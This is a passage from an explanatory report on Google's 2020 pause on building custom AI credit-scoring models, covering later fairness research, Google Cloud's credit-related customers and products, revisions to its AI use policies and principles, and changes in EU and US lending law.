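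The potential gains are larger in countries where many people have no credit history. In *Cracking the Credit Code*, a report by the World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation (IFC), Singhal and ElShazly (2026) estimate that 3 billion people lack an adequate credit history. They mapped 448 firms that score borrowers using other information, such as mobile money records and utility payments, and interviewed more than 30 experts. Eshandi, a lender in Zambia, automatically approves very small loans using mobile money data. Women score slightly higher than men in its model and are more likely to receive another loan.

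The IFC invests in lenders and has a program to expand credit for women, so it has an interest in a hopeful conclusion. Many of its examples also come from the firms themselves. Singhal and ElShazly still call the gains in inclusion "largely incidental", because most firms do not design their models with women in mind. They also found that the new methods mostly complement traditional scoring.

AI may have less human bias to remove in American mortgage lending. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) found that the risk factors they could observe explain most of the racial gap in denials. The unexplained gap is 1 to 2 percentage points, and risk factors they could not observe account for at least part of it. Automated systems that did not use race also approved minority applicants less often. A lender in this market would gain more from finding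 good borrowers whom current scores miss than from replacing its loan officers.

### Refuse, wait or build

On the evidence available in October 2020, a delay was reasonable. Fuster and colleagues had shown that machine learning could benefit groups unequally even without proxies, and there was no agreed measure of fairness that Google could design the system to meet. A permanent refusal would have been harder to justify, since Bartlett's early results suggested that minority applicants fared better with algorithms than with loan officers. Google could also have tested a prototype on the customer's past loans without using it on anyone, which would have given the committee more information than a general argument about history.

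Research since then supports building such systems for some lenders, with safeguards. The lender should choose a measure of fairness before development starts and explain the choice. It should compare the model with its current method, including on people it used to reject. Their record on other debts gives some idea of whether they would have repaid. After launch, the lender should compare defaults and profits by group, as Coots and colleagues did. Google would have good reason to turn down a lender that refused these checks or lacked the data for them.

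Whether research has met Google's condition depends on what the company meant by catching up. Researchers can now measure bias in lending much better than in 2020, and they can reduce a chosen gap almost to zero, with trade-offs that they do not always report. They still have no general remedy for uninformative credit records. It is mathematically impossible for an imperfect model to be fair by every measure when groups repay at different rates, so research can never meet the condition if Google meant that standard. Some projects could probably meet it today if Google meant a model that is demonstrably fairer than a particular lender's current method, but the company would have to examine each one.

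## What Google Cloud did after the refusal

Google confirmed in late 2021 that it had paused custom credit AI. It has not said in its yearly AI governance reports since then whether it lifted, narrowed or renewed that policy. Google Cloud may still follow it or may have dropped it without an announcement. Outsiders can follow only the credit products and customers that the company promotes and the changes it makes to its own rules.

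| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Google confirms that the pause is in force |
| March 2023 | Google bars the use of its generative AI for automated decisions in finance |
| 2024 | Google Cloud publishes Bank Rakyat Indonesia's experiment with fairer credit models |
| December 2024 | Google limits the ban to harmful decisions made without human supervision |
| February 2025 | Google revises its AI Principles and drops its bans on weapons and surveillance uses |
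| March 2026 | A Google Cloud executive endorses a credit-analysis tool from TransUnion, an American credit bureau |
| August 2026 | Google Cloud launches a product for financial firms and promotes two Brazilian credit firms that use its platform |

### Credit scoring on Google's platform

Core AI, a firm in São Paulo, helps other companies start credit programs. *Banking on agents* (Bulkeley and Gondim, 2026), a post on Google Cloud's website, describes how Core AI's software agents use Google's Gemini models to read documents such as rental agreements in under 15 seconds. Google's agent platform then turns the data into "instant credit scores and personalized rates." A company can launch a credit program this way in 25 days, compared with a market average of about 300. Core AI's default rate is about a third of the market average.

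These figures describe speed and losses. A low default rate could mean that Core AI predicts repayment better than its competitors, or that it refuses more people. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 100 would default. A lender that approves everyone has a default rate of 10%. A lender that approves only the 300 safest-looking applicants, 9 of whom default, has a rate of 3%, but it has turned away 609 people who would have repaid. A reader would need Core AI's approval rate to tell the two causes apart, and the approval rate for each group to look for disparate impact. Bulkeley and Gondim give neither. Core AI's system also helps set interest rates, and Coots and colleagues found that an American platform made errors against women when setting rates.

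Bullla, the other Brazilian firm in the post, offers credit and salary advances to people whom banks have historically overlooked. It has issued more than 3.6 million cards and manages more than 2.1 billion reais in credit. It builds and trains its own credit-risk models on Google's platform. Google's committee had people like Bullla's customers in mind when it wrote of widening access to credit. These customers are also likely to have the thin credit files that Blattner and Nelson linked to less accurate scores.

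TransUnion's tool is further from the lending decision. FF News' *TransUnion Advances AI-Driven Credit Intelligence with Google Cloud* (2026) reports that the bureau used Gemini models to build an agent that turns an analyst's plain-language question into an analysis of credit data. TransUnion's data scientists were already using it in March 2026, and customers were to get it within months. The company expects it to cut some work from weeks to hours or minutes. Rohit Bhat, who runs Google Cloud's financial services business, praised the agent as transparent and governed. It explains each step of its analysis, which helps an auditor, but a transparent rule can still have a disparate impact, as a simple income cutoff does.

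An undated case looks most like the work Google refused in 2020. Quantiphi's *Enabling a Consumer Credit Agency to Deploy a Cloud-Based Credit Scoring Model* describes how the company, which builds AI systems for clients, worked with a large credit reporting agency to develop a credit-approval model on Vertex AI, Google's machine learning platform. Quantiphi helped build the model for one customer, as Google would have done in a custom project. Quantiphi does not report a test for bias. The system retrains the model automatically, so the agency would have to repeat any such test regularly.

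Google's marketing for Workspace, its office software, features Scienaptic, which makes AI for credit scoring. Scienaptic used Workspace to help its staff work together, which is not evidence that its credit models run on Google Cloud.

### A product for capital markets and corporate banking

On August 25, 2026, two days before the post about Core AI and Bullla, Google Cloud announced its own financial product. *Introducing Gemini Enterprise for Financial Services* (Kurian, 2026) describes a product for corporate banking and capital markets, where investors trade stocks and bonds. It is not for consumer loans. Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, gives the example of an analyst who has to combine market data, internal models and confidential client files to prepare a deal memo.

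Google Cloud's web page for *Gemini Enterprise for Financial Services* lists "credit research" among the product's uses. There the term means searching for mispriced debt and turning the findings into "actionable trade ideas." Other uses include protecting a portfolio against market swings, tracing who owns a company and preparing bond sales. Google built and runs the main research agent itself.

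An analyst deciding whether a bond is mispriced has to judge whether the borrower will repay, so the product broadly involves creditworthiness. But Google sells it to many customers, so a pause on custom work doesn't cover it. It also hardly raises the concern about harm to people by race and gender that led the Product Review Committee to reject a creditworthiness product in 2019. Business lending is less clear. Google Cloud promises faster underwriting, and a bank could perhaps use the product when lending to small firms. One of the proposals the Deal Review Committee rejected before October 2020 came from a business lender.

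### Did Google keep the pause?

The pause covered custom AI that Google builds for individual customers. Core AI, Bullla and TransUnion built on Google's general tools, and Quantiphi did the work for the credit agency. None of these accounts mentions Google's engineers building a credit model, which would have broken the pause as written, so on this evidence Google kept to it.

The evidence is weak, though, because all of it is marketing. Customer stories credit the customer, and neither Google Cloud nor the customer has much reason to mention engineers who helped in the background.

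Custom work and general tools have also become harder to tell apart. Google Cloud's guidance on AI risk describes organizations that tune its models with their own data for purposes that include assessing risk. Google develops the underlying model, and the customer adapts it and is supposed to consult Google's documentation when evaluating the risks of the whole system. A model that a lender trained from scratch in 2020 got its biases mainly from the lender's own loan records, but a lender that builds on Gemini also gets whatever biases Google's training left in the model. Bowen and colleagues found that changing only an applicant's name could change a language model's lending advice, a kind of bias that a lender did not cause.

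The committee objected that a credit model would learn from past discrimination. A model that Bullla or Quantiphi trains on past loans has the same problem, so it makes no difference to the applicant whose engineers built it. Google earns money from the platform whether its own engineers or another company's build the model.

Google can reasonably defend the narrow scope. A company that rents out computing power cannot easily inspect every customer's data, and lenders know their borrowers and answer to regulators. A ban on all credit modeling would also have blocked useful work, such as Bank Rakyat Indonesia's attempt to correct its models. In 2023, Google described its approach as "shared fate", in which select customers receive tools and test them against their own AI principles or a similar framework.

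This defense explains why Google allowed credit scoring on its platform better than it explains why Google advertises it. Bulkeley and Gondim present "credit decisions in seconds" as a reason to buy. Google chose which lenders to feature and could have first asked them for approval rates by group. It already sets conditions on how customers may use its generative AI, including in finance.

### Google's rules for automated decisions

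Google's conditions for lenders were stricter at first. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (March 14, 2023) barred users from using the company's generative AI for "making automated decisions in domains that affect material or individual rights or well-being". The policy listed finance as the first example and made no exception for decisions that a person supervised.

The version of December 17, 2024 is narrower. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) still lists finance as a high-risk domain, but a decision now breaks the rule only if it has "a material detrimental impact on individual rights" and the user makes it "without human supervision". A lender can therefore use Gemini to help decide on loans if a person supervises the process. Google had not changed this text by August 2026.

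Google presented the new version as a clearer statement of the old one. It wrote in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update "does not introduce any new policies, nor change how we enforce them". TechCrunch's *Google says customers can use its AI in ‘high-risk’ domains* (2024) drew attention to the exception for human supervision. Google replied that human supervision had always been required, according to All Global News' *Google AI in High-Risk Domains*, an anonymous rewrite of the TechCrunch story.

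That reply is hard to reconcile with the 2023 wording. Google may have drafted the old rule badly. It placed the rule in a list of misleading content, next to false claims of expertise, which is an odd place for a ban on automated lending. If Google never enforced the rule against supervised decisions, its account of its own practice is accurate. But a careful lender reading the 2023 policy would have concluded that it could not use the technology for loan decisions at all.

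In the same update, Google removed the 2023 policy's ban on content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts on people", particularly in connection with protected characteristics, and the 2024 policy has no equivalent. The new policy still forbids breaking the law and violating other people's rights, so it covers unlawful discrimination, but a disparate impact that the law allows would be harder to challenge.

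Human supervision is also a poor safeguard against disparate impact. A reviewer who looks at one application can notice a misread payslip or a missing source of income. But a disparate impact appears only when someone compares many applicants, so a reviewer could find each decision sensible and miss the pattern. Bartlett and colleagues found bias among loan officers, and reviewers may be biased too. Google's policy does not define supervision, so either a clerk who confirms each refusal or a team that audits approval rates every month might satisfy it, though the team would be far more likely to find a disparate impact.

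The policy applies only to generative AI, in services that refer to the policy. It would probably cover Core AI's use of Gemini. Bulkeley and Gondim do not mention whether a person supervises the firm's instant scores. The policy would not cover a conventional model that a lender trains on its loan records.

### The AI Principles since 2025

The committees had based their decisions on Google's 2018 AI Principles, which the company replaced in February 2025. The new text is shorter, and Google describes its three themes as bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* reported the change that drew the most attention, the end of the bans on weapons and surveillance. Google's list of applications it would not pursue had never included credit scoring, so removing those bans did not directly affect lending.

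Other edits matter more for credit. In 2018 Google promised to avoid unjust impacts related to a list of characteristics that included race, gender and income. In the revised principles it still commits to avoiding unfair bias, as one purpose of its design, testing and monitoring, but it no longer lists the characteristics. Google also dropped its commitment to consider whether it was supplying a general tool or a custom solution, which had given the committee a basis in the principles for treating custom credit models more strictly.

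Under the new text, a reviewer could still reject a lending model for unfair bias, but would have less specific wording to cite. Google describes the core of the revised principles as pursuing projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, a test similar to one it had in 2018. Reviewers applying this test to credit can weigh the people who would gain access to loans against those the model would wrongly refuse, and they might approve a model with some disparate impact.

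The pause was a Google Cloud policy and not part of the principles, so revising the principles neither ended nor renewed it. In February 2026 Google said its work was guided by the principles it had updated in 2025, and did not mention a newer version.

### Outside law and Foster's argument

In the Reuters article carried by Claims Journal (2021), Congressman Bill Foster suggested that firms may stay out of the most sensitive areas until the rules are clear. If he is right about Google, clear rules should make it more willing to build credit models for customers.

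Europe has gone furthest toward such rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, six months after the committee's vote. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the European Union adopted the law in 2024. It classifies AI as high-risk if it evaluates individuals' creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, unless the AI is used to detect fraud. A system that scores only companies falls outside this category.

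The Act places most duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, who must examine the training data for possible bias, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. A provider can be a company that has someone else build a system and puts it into service under its own name. If Google built a credit model for a bank on those terms, the bank would carry most of the duties, although Google would have to give the bank the information it needed to comply. Google would therefore have less legal exposure in Europe than might be expected of the system's builder.

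The Act set August 2, 2026 for these duties to begin. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. If the postponement is adopted in time, the duties will not bind a European lender in late 2026; otherwise they will.

American law has moved the other way. In July 2026 the federal consumer finance regulator removed disparate impact from its rules on equal credit, though the lawsuit filed in October could restore it. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. Home loans also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this law allows disparate impact claims. A mortgage lender and a credit card company could therefore face different legal risks for using similar models.

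American lenders don't yet have the clear rules that Foster described, but many face less legal risk than in 2020. If legal risk was Google's main reason for the pause, the company now has less reason to keep it for American customers. Its stated reason was that a model would repeat past discrimination, and the change in the law doesn't reduce that danger.
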